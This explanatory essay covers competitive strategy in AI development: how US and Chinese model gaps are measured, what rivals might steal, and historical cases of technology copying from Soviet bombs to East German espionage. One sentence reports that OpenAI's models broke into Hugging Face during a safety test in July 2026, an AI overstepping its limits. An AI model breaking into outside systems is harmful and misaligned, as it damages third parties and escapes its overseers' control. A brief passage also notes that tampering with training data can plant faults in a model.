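# Leading, matching and preventing theft: competitive strategy in AI development

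## What a leader in AI has, and the choices before it

Competitive strategy in AI development concerns what a state or company that is ahead in artificial intelligence should do about those behind it. It covers how much a lead is worth, how technology reaches rivals, and what governments and firms do to keep an advantage or manage without one. Most of the debate in 2025 and 2026 is about the United States and China, because they are home to almost all the companies that build frontier models, the most capable general AI models at a given time.

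The leading American AI companies, known in the field as laboratories or labs, are Anthropic (maker of the Claude models), OpenAI (GPT) and Google (Gemini). Meta (Muse) and SpaceXAI (Grok) are also contenders. IT之家's *AI 大模型周榜* (2026), a late-November table of blind user votes on the website Arena, includes the Chinese developers Moonshot (Kimi), Alibaba (Qwen), DeepSeek, Tencent and Xiaomi. Z.ai and MiniMax belong in the same group. The American and Chinese governments are also parties to the competition. American companies are ahead. On 3 December 2026 Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 led the field, and *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) put the best model that anyone may download, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, about three months behind. Other measures give longer gaps. In the spring CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI, found that DeepSeek V4 Pro was eight months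 behind. None of these measures covers models that labs keep to themselves.

### How a frontier model is made and used

A frontier model is a neural network, made of layers of simple calculating units joined by connections. Each connection has a number, called a weight, that sets its strength. Training produces the weights by running examples through the network and adjusting the weights slightly whenever the output is wrong, so engineers do not write them by hand.

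Research comes before training and takes most of the money. It uses compute, the processing power needed to train, test and run models. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on compute for research and development in 2024, with only about a tenth going to the final training runs for its released models. The rest went to experiments, generating artificial training data, and models that were never released. Final training runs took about 23% and 12% at MiniMax and Z.ai, two much smaller Chinese companies that disclosed their spending to list on the Hong Kong stock exchange. These estimates cover only three companies and depend on assumptions about chip prices and usage, but the pattern held across budgets that differed by a factor of more than twenty.

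The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the work of more than 100 independent experts, describes the stages that follow once researchers have settled on a design, though in practice they overlap. Developers first collect and clean enormous amounts of text, images and sound. In pre-training, the model learns from billions or trillions of examples. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips and produces a base model with broad knowledge. In post-training, the developer refines the base model, partly with worked examples and partly with reinforcement learning, a method that rewards good outputs and penalises bad ones. Post-training takes less compute than pre-training but much more human labour. Building a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

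Developers test their models throughout development, and before a release they and outside specialists also check for dangerous abilities, such as breaking into computers. The Axios article *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) reports that some testers say they now get days for this work instead of weeks. Testing also carries risks. In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a safety test.

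A laboratory usually runs a new model internally before releasing it to customers. Staff use it to write code and run experiments, so a better model helps to build the next one. Recursive self-improvement is the term for AI systems doing a growing share of the work of building their successors. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026), in *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, expect that at a laboratory close to automating its research, a model will be worth more for this internal work than for its sales. This forecast explains why so much of the argument about theft concerns models not yet on the market.

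A developer can release a model as closed or open-weight. With a closed model, customers send requests to the developer's computers and get answers back. With an open-weight model, the developer publishes the weights and anyone may download them. In the Brookings podcast *Are the US and China really in an AI “race”?* (2026), R. David Edelman, a former White House official, compared the closed model to a restaurant and the open one to a recipe. The recipe comparison slightly overstates what users get, because many open-weight releases leave out the training data. Users can run and modify such a model but could not recreate it from scratch. A developer cannot recall weights after publishing them, and users can strip out the safeguards more easily than they can with a closed model.

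### What a rival might want

The finished weights are the most obvious target for theft. Situational Awareness' *Lock Down the Labs*, an essay urging much tighter security, describes a model as "just a large file of numbers on a server". Moonshot's Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, which here means weights, according to Business Standard's *China's Moonshot launches world's largest open AI model, nears US rivals*. At one byte each, they would fill 2.8 terabytes, which fits on a portable drive. *Lock Down the Labs* overstates the danger when it argues that stealing a model's weights is all an adversary needs to do to match decades of work. The thief also needs enough chips to run the model, as do Kimi K3's lawful users, according to Digital Trends' *New open-weight AI from China is toppling the best of OpenAI*. The stolen model will also become outdated, and the file doesn't include instructions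 for making the next one.

Those instructions are the algorithmic insights, the methods and know-how for building a model, held in code, documents and people's heads. If a laboratory spends nine-tenths of its research compute finding out what works, a competitor that learns the answer can avoid most of that spending. Denain and Wu list several ways to learn it, including published papers, rumour, and study of how a rival's model behaves. A competitor can also use distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model. Sometimes just knowing that something is possible is enough to send researchers in the right direction. If companies behind the frontier caught up only in these ways, they should spend a larger share of their compute on final training runs. MiniMax does and Z.ai does not, so the spending data are inconclusive. Insights are also hard to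 guard. RAND, an American policy research institute, describes their exposure as broad and centred on people, and treats compartmentalisation, in which each employee sees only part of the work, as a core principle of defence.

Compute differs from both because chips can't be copied like files. A rival has to buy, rent or smuggle them, or learn to manufacture them. OpenAI has committed to about $50 billion of compute in 2026, roughly triple its 2025 budget, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer*. Spending is also far higher in the US than in China. In *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*, testimony to a committee of the US House of Representatives, Chan (2026) compared Alibaba's plan to invest over $53 billion in AI across three years with the $650 billion that four American companies planned to spend in 2026 alone. Compute also helps laboratories produce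 insights. Those short of chips try to compensate with better ideas, and DeepSeek has had real success at this, but Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* points out that finding out whether a new method works at scale itself takes a lot of compute.

The remaining asset is skilled people and the data they prepare. People take insights with them when they change jobs, which is mostly lawful. Data takes labour to collect, filter and label, and Thiergart and colleagues say laboratories must also protect it because an attacker who can tamper with training data can plant faults in the model. The American advantage is least clear in this asset. According to Chan, Chinese researchers made up as much as half of those represented at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, in 2022. American researchers also recognise the work of Chinese laboratories as original.

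### Three aims that pull against each other

A leader can try to widen its lead, the distance between it and a rival, which people in this debate usually measure in months. Anthropic's policy paper *2028* (2026) argues that the United States and its allies could lock in a lead of 12 to 24 months over China if they act now. The most ambitious goal is a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to let its holder prevent all rivals from catching up.

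A leader can also try to prevent rivals from acquiring what it has. States do this with export controls, which are legal limits on selling or supplying a technology abroad. In AI, these mainly apply to chips. Laboratories rely on security, commonly measured on a scale that RAND published in 2024. It runs from SL1, protection against amateurs, to SL5, protection that could plausibly withstand the top-priority operations of the most capable states. In its paper, Anthropic calls for tighter chip controls and action against distillation in order to widen the lead. Anthropic competes for customers with the Chinese companies that those measures would hold back.

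A leader can also settle for matching, which means aiming to stay level with a rival or close behind. The familiar way to do this is to be a fast follower, letting others make discoveries first and reproducing them soon afterwards at lower cost. A party that stops trying to be ahead can put the effort elsewhere. Chan describes Chinese policy in roughly these terms, saying that officials care less about reaching human-level AI first than about putting cheap, efficient models to work in factories, hospitals and government offices. Anthropic, by contrast, thinks Beijing is highly motivated to become the leading AI power, although it also thinks wide adoption could make up for somewhat weaker models.

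Matching is easily confused with deliberate slowdown, which means developing frontier AI below the fastest possible speed, by choice or by law. Advocates of slowdown call it "pacing". But a developer can slow down while still leading, or match a rival while moving at full speed. Anthropic, for example, wants a longer lead over China, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, also wants the frontier to move more slowly. His essay *We Must Pace the Frontier: Part 2* sets out what he wants from AI legislation, the newsletter writer thezvi reported in *AI #197*.

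A hypothetical example shows how the aims conflict. Suppose a rival progresses only through leakage, meaning everything it gains from the leader's work, lawfully or not, and each advance reaches it after four months. If the leader doubles the speed of its research by buying more chips and hiring more people, the rival's progress also doubles in speed four months later. The leader is still four months ahead. Those months now represent twice as much progress, which may be worth having, but the leader's spending has also made its rival improve twice as fast.

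Now suppose the leader chooses secrecy instead. It splits its researchers into closed teams, and the delay grows from four months to six. But people who cannot see one another's results repeat mistakes and miss connections, and research slows by a third. Six months at two-thirds speed produces the same progress as four months at full speed, so the longer delay does not increase the leader's advantage in capability. A delay of eight months would have increased it. The slowdown in this example is made up, but the friction behind it is real. Under the draft SL5 standard, all code must be tested and signed before it runs on the systems that hold the most sensitive weights, and Thiergart and colleagues concede that training one model across several sites may be infeasible under their rules.

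A leader content to match its rival would make neither purchase. It could even slow down without falling behind this particular rival, which can copy only what already exists. A rival with good research of its own would overtake a leader that slowed down.

### What a state can do and a firm cannot

Anthropic expected about $4.5 billion of revenue in 2025 against expenses of about $9.7 billion, according to figures that Epoch AI compiled from press reports. A company in that position cannot withhold its best model for long, because it has to sell access or persuade investors that it soon will. But any customer who can query the model can also collect its answers, and some customers work for competitors. AI Frontiers' *The Hidden AI Frontier* points out that waiting for the public release leaves a thief months behind, so one who wants to match the leader has to steal the internal model.

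A state does not depend on sales, and it has powers that no firm has. It can compel companies to submit to inspection, subsidise them and forbid sales. Chan testified that China has set up a $138 billion national venture fund whose main targets include AI for robots and other machines. The US government has restricted the export of advanced chips to China since October 2022. In June 2026 it had Anthropic withdraw its Fable and Mythos models over security concerns, Business Standard reported. Anthropic was unable to sell Fable, a leading product, for a time, but the model has since returned to the market.

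The contrast commentators often draw between private investment in America and state planning in China is partly right, though Moonshot also depends on investors, like its American competitors, and was seeking another $2 billion from them this summer. There is a sharper difference between a company's rivals and its country's. Google threatens OpenAI as much as any company in Beijing does, and American laboratories are hurrying largely because they are racing one another. If an idea leaks from OpenAI to Google, OpenAI loses part of its lead but the United States loses nothing, whereas a leak of the same idea to Moonshot hurts both OpenAI and the country.

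## What counts as a lead and how it is measured

How far the United States leads China depends on what is being measured. Most headlines are about capability, meaning how well each country's best model performs. But a country can also lead in compute, in deployment (how widely its companies, government and armed forces use AI) or in the speed of its research. It can be well ahead in one of these and behind in another.

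### Four kinds of lead

RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (May 2025) predicted that Chinese models would match American ones that year, while putting American compute at roughly ten times China's. Both can be true, because training one strong model takes only a fraction of a country's chips. A country with few chips can concentrate them on one project, but it will have fewer companies at the frontier and run fewer experiments and fewer copies of the model. This argument still holds, although the prediction was premature. At the end of 2025, no Chinese model had passed OpenAI's o3, released that April, on the Epoch Capabilities Index, Epoch AI's combined score from many tests.

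Compute limits how many copies of a model an economy can run, but having the compute doesn't guarantee that people will use them. China is ahead on some measures of use. The Next Web (2026), summarising Stanford University's AI Index, reported that China installs industrial robots at nine times the American rate, although private investment in AI is 23 times higher in the US. Robot installations are a rough measure of AI use, since many robots repeat fixed movements and don't rely on frontier models.

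The evidence from software is also mixed. OpenRouter is a marketplace that gives developers access to hundreds of models. Eight of its ten most used models in August 2026 were open-weight, and seven of those were Chinese, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. Yet closed models took 96% of OpenRouter's revenue between May and September 2025. OpenRouter also serves developers who shop around, so its figures are a poor guide to either country's whole economy. Military use is even harder to compare because armed forces publish so little. Chan testified that China's military and security agencies have long sought AI for attack and defence, but this is not evidence that they use it.

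Outsiders can't observe research speed directly, so they usually infer it from how fast a laboratory's scores rise. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the newsletter writer scaling01 (2026) calculated that Z.ai, though still behind OpenAI, was gaining 16.2 points a year on the Capabilities Index, compared with 14.3 for OpenAI and 25 for Anthropic. These figures overstate followers' research speed, because a follower's progress includes whatever it has learned from the leader.

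Epoch AI found that progress on its Capabilities Index sped up by about 90% in April 2024, so a lead that stayed at seven months would have nearly doubled in points.

### Turning scores into months

A benchmark is a set of tasks for scoring models. To express a gap in months, an analyst works out how long ago the leader had the rival's current score, which scaling01 calls the backward-looking gap. The forward-looking gap is how long the rival will take to reach the leader's current score, so measuring it requires a forecast.

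Laboratories release models every few weeks or months, so two scores rarely match exactly. The answer therefore depends on how the analyst fills in the space between releases. Suppose a leader and a rival have released these models, with invented scores:

| Release date | Leader's score | Rival's score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 January | 100 | no release |
| 1 April | 109 | 90 |
| 1 July | 118 | 96 |
| 1 October | 127 | 114 |

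On 1 October, the rival is probably between three and six months behind the leader. The leader's first model to reach 114 came out in July, which gives a gap of three months. That is probably too short, since the leader's steady progress would have taken it past 114 some time before July. Counting from April, when the leader's last model below 114 came out, gives six months, which is probably too long.

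A regression line is the straight line that best fits all of a party's scores over time. The leader's line rises by three points a month. The rival's line rises by four points a month and stands at 112 in October, two points below the score of its actual model, because its July release was weak. The leader's line passed 112 on 1 May, so the gap is five months.

An analyst could also measure how long the rival took to reach the score of one of the leader's older models. The rival first passed the leader's January score of 100 in October, nine months later.

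All of this arithmetic is correct. The regression line is the best guide if the rival's October model was a lucky jump, but if the rival has found a faster way to work, the line will overstate the gap until more models come out. On these trends, the rival would reach the leader's October score in just under four months and catch up with the leader after fifteen months.

### Why the estimates differ

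Epoch AI's average gap of seven months between American and Chinese models covers 2023 through 2025, so it does not show where the gap stands now. For each day, its analysts took the best Chinese model and counted back to the last day when the best American model was no better, treating scores within one point as equal. On the invented scores, this rule gives three months, the shortest of the answers. The real gap peaked at 14 months in May 2024, when a Chinese model first passed OpenAI's GPT-4, and has been as short as four months.

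Raschka's figure of about three months comes from similar counting, but it is the gap between open-weight and closed models on a single day. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind Claude Fable 5.1 when Moonshot published the weights on 4 November 2026. By 3 December it was 93 days behind, because the gap grows by a day every day until the next release. An average over all days is therefore longer than the gap on release days. Some open-weight models are American rather than Chinese, and the best of these, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

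Barry's October 2026 figure of six to seven months, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, covers only cybersecurity. It is for Z.ai's GLM-5.3, because Kimi K3.1 Pro was not out yet. The gap also depends on the type of cybersecurity task. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a July analysis by the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI), put the earlier GLM-5.2 four months behind on 70 short tasks and nearly seven months behind on simulated attacks against whole networks, one of which would take a human expert about 20 hours. AISI treats the network result as weaker evidence because it has fewer tests of that kind.

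The choice of tests can affect the measured lead more than the method of counting does. yaroslavvb's *How far behind is open-source AI?* puts DeepSeek V4 Pro 2.2 months behind on the index of Artificial Analysis, a company that compares models. The model was about five months behind on AISI's short tasks and more than seven behind on AISI's network attacks. CAISI's eight-month estimate came from nine benchmarks in subjects from mathematics to software engineering.

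Artificial Analysis chooses by hand how much each test counts, and scaling01 calculates that 58% of the total goes to short coding problems and tests of agents, which are models that carry out multi-step tasks. The Capabilities Index instead estimates the difficulty of each test from the results. In simplified form:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−s(c − d)))

Here c is the model's capability, d is the difficulty of the benchmark, and s is how sharply the benchmark separates weaker models from stronger ones. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty scores 50% on it. Fitting all these values together puts models on one scale even when they have not been tested on the same benchmarks.

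scaling01 found that Moonshot's Kimi K3 trailed American models by 1.2 to 1.6 months on the Artificial Analysis index in July 2026, depending on whether one counts from the next American model above or below it. The same comparison on the Capabilities Index gave 4.4 to 5.3 months, and regression lines gave 6.1 months. If the trends continued, Chinese models would overtake American ones in late 2027 on the Artificial Analysis index but never on the Capabilities Index.

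In the more pessimistic forecast for China, scaling01 projected that the Chinese trend on the Capabilities Index would reach the level of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in March 2027, 11 months after that model's launch. But on the index that Raschka used, Kimi K3.1 Pro had passed Claude Fable 5, a model of about the same ability, by 4 November 2026, seven months after Mythos Preview's launch. This suggests that the forecast was too pessimistic, although the comparison is rough because the indexes differ.

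Gaps measured in points and in months can also be inconsistent within one index. Between January and May 2026, Epoch AI put open-weight models four months, or eight points, behind closed ones. Epoch AI also found that the frontier has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, and at that pace gaining eight points takes about seven months. At Anthropic's pace of 25 points a year, it takes just under four. Percentages are even less informative. Stanford's AI Index put the gap between the best American and Chinese models at 2.7%, The Next Web reported, but this could represent a few weeks of work or many months.

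### Familiar tests and hidden models

Developers can tune a model for the tests used to judge it. The LessWrong post *How far behind are open models?* compared results on 17 benchmarks and found open-weight models four to six months behind on public benchmarks and eight to ten months behind on private ones, whose questions developers cannot see. Tuning for the public benchmarks is a likely reason for the difference, though the private ones may also happen to test skills at which open-weight models are worse. Such tuning isn't necessarily cheating, since developers can do it without copying test questions.

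Interconnects reports that leading American laboratories pay very high prices for new training environments, which are practice tasks with automatic marking, and that followers, often in China, buy them later at a steep discount. It adds that sellers can build an environment to resemble a test in a well-known index. A follower that tunes its model on such an environment can catch up faster on the index than in ordinary use.

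Developers also choose which results to publish. Moonshot released 35 scores for Kimi K3, of which 24 were for vision or agents, and none covered cybersecurity or very long documents. It also left out FrontierMath, a hard mathematics test on which, as scaling01 noted, the model was behind GPT-5.2 Pro, then seven months old. SPAR (2026), a research project, checked 194 pairs of scores and found that laboratories' own figures were five percentage points higher than independent ones, with no significant difference between American and Chinese laboratories. For these reasons, CAISI's estimate of eight months for DeepSeek V4 Pro, which rests partly on tests that developers could not see, deserves more weight than the estimate of 2.2 months from the Artificial Analysis index.

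Most scores also leave out cost, and this omission can favour either side. According to thezvi's *On Kimi K3*, Moonshot ran Kimi K3's benchmarks at maximum effort, which uses far more computation than rivals typically spend on similar tests. But on tasks that both models solved reliably, AISI paid $6.12 per task for GLM-5.2 and $15.17 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, at list prices.

Secrecy hides another part of the lead. According to scaling01, Anthropic's staff had access to Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026, and a limited group of outsiders got it on 7 April. The public got a model of similar ability, Fable 5, on 9 June. Dating the American frontier by public releases therefore puts this advance three and a half months late, if the February version was as good as the one Anthropic later launched.

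Chinese laboratories also use models internally before releasing them, so only the extra time that American laboratories wait adds to the American lead. ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology, says Chinese laboratories tend to rush models out, and it adds two months to the seven-month average to account for this. The two-month figure is one writer's estimate, and outsiders have little evidence to check it against.

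### Counting compute

Estimates of the American advantage over China in compute range from about 5:1 to more than 16:1, partly because they count different things. RAND's estimate of 10:1 compares national totals, including the chips that serve ordinary users. In RAND's own chart, however, the United States has 77% and China has 12%, which is closer to 6:1. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, also compares whole countries but uses 5:1, and points out that both countries divide their chips among many companies and uses.

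The sixteen-to-one figure comes from the Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, and compares the top American laboratories with Chinese ones. ChinaTalk reports that it includes computing power Chinese laboratories rent abroad. The ratio would be higher if it counted only chips inside China, or if rules on renting were tightened. eWeek's *China's AI Industry Confronts Compute Gap With US* reports that Lin Junyang, technical lead of Alibaba's Qwen models, put the American laboratories' advantage at ten to a hundred times. If the national and laboratory estimates are both right, the top American laboratories have a larger share of their country's chips than Chinese laboratories do, though the estimates also come from different dates.

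Even with a perfect count of chips, analysts would still need to choose a measure of performance to compare them. They usually add up the operations that the chips can perform per second. But Epoch AI explains that running a model also depends on memory bandwidth, the rate at which a chip can move data between its memory and its processors. The gap between two countries could be smaller on one of these measures than on the other.

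A large advantage in compute produces a much smaller one in capability, because each step up in capability takes several times more compute than the last. IFP estimates that a sixteen-to-one advantage in compute should give a lead of about 13 months, though distillation erases about half of it, according to ChinaTalk. Sixteen is four doublings, so each doubling adds a little over three months. At that rate, a ten-to-one advantage would give a lead of about 11 months, and five-to-one between seven and eight. Deployment capacity, however, grows in proportion to compute. Ten times as many equally good chips can run ten times as many copies of the same model, which is why RAND considers total compute a better measure of American strength than the gap between the best models.

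## How technology has passed to rivals in earlier races

How long a lead lasts depends partly on how fast the leader's technology reaches everyone else. Earlier races are good evidence on this because historians and economists have since read the files of some of the countries that copied the technology.

Technology reaches rivals through at least six channels. In espionage, spies or hackers take secret information. In reverse engineering, a rival takes apart a finished product to learn how to make another. Hiring brings in people who already know the work. Samuel Slater served an apprenticeship in an English cotton mill, emigrated to the United States in 1789 and rebuilt the machinery there from memory. Purchase covers components, licences and sometimes whole production lines. Publication includes patents, scientific papers and official reports. The Smyth Report, which the US government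 published in August 1945, described how the country had made the material for atomic bombs. The last channel is the knowledge that a thing can be done, as when the bombing of Hiroshima showed other governments that an atomic bomb would work.

Lawful channels can matter as much as espionage. *Factors influencing the advancement of China's military technology*, testimony to the USCC, a commission that advises the US Congress, attributes China's better weapons to improved manufacturing and to foreign components and technology obtained through commerce as well as spying.

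Most of these channels carry tacit knowledge poorly, meaning the know-how that people pick up by doing a job and cannot fully write down. In the early 1970s, the sociologist Harry Collins studied British laboratories that were trying to build a new kind of laser. None managed it from written sources alone, and all the laboratories that succeeded had been in contact with people who had already built one.

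Mauro Gilli, a researcher on military technology, told Gady (2019), in *Andrea and Mauro Gilli on Why China Can't Steal Its Way to Military Technological Superiority*, that stolen designs may be out of date or incomplete, and may not explain how to fit the parts together or make the materials. Even a design's original owner can lose this knowledge. Gilli and Gilli (2019), in *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet*, describe how the United States tried to remake Fogbank, a secret material in its nuclear warheads. It had made Fogbank in the 1980s, but few records survived and almost all the experienced staff had left. Relearning the process took ten years and more than $90 million.

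### Two Soviet copies

The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb on 29 August 1949. Its design closely followed the American plutonium bomb that destroyed Nagasaki. Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist at the Los Alamos laboratory, had given Soviet intelligence a detailed description of the American bomb in 1945. The description covered implosion, which uses precisely shaped explosives to squeeze a ball of plutonium until it detonates. Implosion had been one of the hardest design problems of the American project.

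Even after it had the American design, the Soviet Union needed another four years to build a bomb. The Americans had taken about three, from when the army took over their project in 1942 to the first test in July 1945. The Soviet Union was short of uranium, had no reactors to turn it into plutonium, and was recovering from a devastating war. Soviet search teams found more than 100 tonnes of uranium compounds in occupied Germany, and Igor Kurchatov, the project's scientific director, thought this find saved about a year. His scientists also repeated many of the American calculations and measurements, because the stolen papers might have contained mistakes or deliberate falsehoods.

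Most estimates of the time espionage saved the Soviet Union fall between one and three years. David Holloway, in *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994), judged that the country could have built a bomb by 1951 or 1952 without intelligence about the American one. A committee of the US Congress concluded in 1951 that spies had advanced the Soviet programme by at least 18 months. Both figures are guesses, but they suggest that espionage only partly explains why the first Soviet test, in 1949, came as such a surprise, because in 1948 the CIA had thought mid-1953 the most likely date. American analysts had also underrated Soviet physicists, who used the American design first because they knew it worked, then in 1951 tested their own, which was lighter and more powerful.

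The Soviet Union developed its Tu-4 bomber by reverse engineering under almost ideal conditions. In 1944 three American B-29 heavy bombers landed in the Soviet Far East after raids on Japanese targets. The Soviet Union, not yet at war with Japan, kept them. Stalin ordered an exact copy in 1945. Andrei Tupolev's design bureau took one aircraft apart, flew another for tests and kept the third whole for reference. The copy first flew in May 1947, about two years after the order, and Soviet factories built more than 800.

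Soviet engineers had a complete, working B-29 to copy, but not the industry that had made it. American aluminium sheet came in fractions of an inch, while Soviet mills rolled metric thicknesses. Rounding every sheet up would have made the bomber too heavy, and rounding down too weak, so the engineers had to recalculate the thickness part by part. They fitted a Soviet engine instead of copying the American one. Hundreds of factories and institutes learned to make unfamiliar materials and instruments, which probably helped the Soviet Union as much as the bomber did. Their copy, the Tu-4, entered service around 1949, five years after the B-29 first saw combat. Jet fighters were already making both bombers obsolete, and Soviet-built jets shot down B-29s over Korea soon afterwards.

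### Have weapons become harder to copy?

Gilli and Gilli think successes like these were easier to achieve in the past. In the journal *International Security*, they dispute a common assumption among international relations scholars that latecomers can catch up cheaply by copying. They argue that the growing complexity of weapons has created two barriers.

Copying advanced technology now demands more absorptive capacity, meaning the laboratories, test facilities, skilled workers and past experience that a country needs before it can use foreign know-how. In the early twentieth century, general industrial skill met much of that need. Rolls-Royce, a car maker, was delivering a reliable aircraft engine within a year of entering the business. But combat aircraft went from hundreds of components in the 1930s to 300,000 in the 2010s. A machine with n parts has n(n − 1)/2 pairs of parts that could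 interfere with each other, which is about 45,000 pairs for 300 parts and 45 billion for 300,000. Most of those pairs never interact, but engineers have to find the ones that do. Software has also become more complex, from 1,000 lines of code in the F-4 fighter of 1958 to 5.6 million in the F-35 of 2015.

The second barrier is that the necessary knowledge is now mostly tacit, and no individual holds much of it. More than 6,000 engineers worked on the F-35, so a defector could bring only a fraction of the knowledge a rival needs.

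A Soviet attempt to copy American submarine propellers shows that a country can have the information to make a technology but lack the capacity. The Soviet Union learned how the US Navy made its quiet propellers through the spy ring of John Walker, an American naval officer, but its milling machines were not accurate enough to make them. In the early 1980s it bought better machines from Toshiba Machine of Japan, with control systems from the Norwegian firm Kongsberg, in breach of Western export controls.

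Gilli and Gilli test their theory on two rising powers. In 1906 Britain commissioned HMS *Dreadnought*, a battleship whose speed and heavy guns made every existing battleship obsolete. Germany had been building modern warships for little more than a decade, and its navy had ignored early intelligence about the design. Germany still produced comparable ships within three to five years, helped by the steelmaker Krupp and a strong chemical industry. At the Battle of Jutland in 1916, German and British guns hit their targets at nearly the same rate. Germany had only limited access to British technology, so the case is better evidence of what a capable industry can do once it knows what to aim for than of what theft can achieve.

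China had far more help with its J-20, an answer to the American F-22 stealth fighter. Hackers took about 50 terabytes of data from Pentagon servers in 2007, 2009 and 2011, including designs of stealth fighters. China had also obtained the wreck of an F-117, an earlier stealth aircraft that came down in Serbia in 1999. The J-20 still took about 20 years from launch to service, as long as the F-22. When it entered service in 2017, it had weaker engines than the F-22 and a shape easier for radar to detect. It also wasn't much cheaper. Gilli and Gilli cite estimates of $100 million to $120 million for each J-20 and $143 million for each F-22. They put the saving at 14 to 20%, but those figures give 16 to 30%.

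An engine that China bought openly is even better evidence that tacit knowledge matters. In 1976 Rolls-Royce sold China the rights and machinery to make its Spey jet engine. Holderness, Velazquez and colleagues report in *Powering Proliferation* that people expected production to start in about ten years, but the line made no Chinese-made engines until 2013. Secrecy can't explain the delay, because China had the rights, the machines and Rolls-Royce's help. China's political upheavals and weak industry in the 1970s may explain some of it.

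### The replies, and what China did next

Robert Farley, who also writes on military technology, accepted much of this argument but disputed how widely it applies. In *From the Dreadnought to Modern Stealth* (The Diplomat, 2019), he pointed out that the *Dreadnought* mostly combined existing technologies, whereas stealth needed new research. If so, Germany may have found the *Dreadnought* easier to match for reasons unrelated to when it was built. He also argued that the spread of missiles and even nuclear weapons depends largely on whether governments choose to build them, and that the original article had left out export controls and the lawful arms trade.

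Gilli and Gilli answered in The Diplomat's *China's Rise and Modern Military Technology* (2019) that the *Dreadnought* was the most complex weapon of its day and that the F-22 also built on earlier work. The F-117 looked as big as a golf ball on radar, and the F-22 reduced this to a marble. This is a fair defence of the comparison, but it doesn't deal with missiles or nuclear weapons. Their theory works best for the most complex machines, and Farley's examples are a good reason not to apply it to all military technology.

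They told Gady that the objection they heard most often was that a country that is determined enough will find a way. They replied that China had worked on fighter engines since the 1980s and spent more than $20 billion on them in a decade, yet its best engines still exploded in ground tests. One of their sources said in 2018 that the problems had no fundamental solution.

China has since found the engine its J-20 fighter lacked. FlightGlobal reported that as late as December 2025 the Pentagon expected only gradual progress on Chinese engines. In January 2026 the J-20's manufacturer released pictures of the aircraft flying with what looked like that engine, the WS-15, according to Army Recognition's *China's J-20A stealth fighter finally flies with WS-15 engines*. VietNamNet's *Tiêm kích J-20A lột xác kinh điển thách thức mọi đối thủ* reports that the new version is in series production and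 that its engine produces more thrust than the F-22's.

China's determination did succeed, but only after more than 25 years of work on that engine and some two decades after the F-22 entered service. Gilli and Gilli claimed that China could not catch up in a fraction of the time and cost, not that it was bound to fail, and on engines they have been right about the time.

### What spying did for East Germany

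Individual cases can't show how much espionage helps an economy as a whole. The best evidence on that comes from East Germany, whose foreign intelligence service left behind a database of what its informants in the West had sent home. *Industrial Espionage and Productivity* (Glitz and Meyersson, 2020) uses this database to study the years from 1970 to 1989. According to an earlier version of the paper (Glitz and Meyersson, 2017), the database lists 189,725 pieces of information, each with its arrival date, source and keywords describing its content.

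The two economists used the keywords to match each item to an industry. They also calculated each industry's total factor productivity, which measures how much it produces from a given amount of labour and capital. They then tested whether the productivity gap between West and East Germany narrowed more in industries that had recently received more stolen information, allowing for each side's own research and for how far behind the East German industry had started. In the 2017 version, an increase of one standard deviation in the information received, a fairly large difference, cut the gap by 6.9 percentage points on a logarithmic scale.

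This pattern alone would not prove that espionage was the cause, because East Germany might have sent its spies after industries that were about to improve anyway. So Glitz and Meyersson repeated the analysis using only informants already in place at the start, and then using the sudden loss of particular informants. Both checks gave somewhat larger effects. Stolen information also had no effect on West Germany's productivity gap with other developed countries, as one would expect if only East Germany was using it.

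The published article estimates that without espionage, the ratio of East German to West German productivity would have been 13.3% lower at the end of the Cold War. For example, an economy at 40% of the West German level would have been at about 35%. The 2017 version estimated a much smaller effect. Without espionage, the productivity gap, which stood at 189%, would have been 6.3 percentage points wider, equivalent to a ratio only 2 or 3% lower. Espionage fairly clearly helped East Germany, but the size of the effect is much less certain.

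A relatively small number of high-quality items accounted for most of the benefit, which was largest in industries already close to the West German level. This fits the idea of absorptive capacity, since firms that nearly know how to do something can make the most of stolen information about it.

Espionage also appears to have reduced East Germany's own research. Industries that received more stolen information applied for fewer patents. Patents are an imperfect measure, because a firm can hardly patent what it has stolen. But the historian Kristie Macrakis, using intelligence files, also concluded that spying drained resources from East German innovation and that its secrecy harmed science. She considers the programme a failure, while Glitz and Meyersson consider it a success, partly because they are answering different questions. In a news story that OODA Loop carried, Meyersson described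 espionage as a way to keep up and "not a strategy to become a world leader".

Western export controls were one reason East Germany spied so much. As the United States and its allies tightened their embargo in the 1980s, East Germany relied more on informants for technology it could not buy.

### Where AI fits

Model weights are easier to copy than anything in these cases, except perhaps the silkworm eggs that two monks smuggled from China to the Byzantine Empire in the sixth century, a theft that Glitz and Meyersson mention. Tupolev's engineers had a whole B-29 to study but still had to manufacture every part of their copy. The smuggled eggs hatched into silkworms, so the Byzantines did not have to understand how a silkworm makes silk, although they did need mulberry leaves to feed it. Similarly, a thief can use stolen weights without knowing how to train a model, but needs chips to run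 them.

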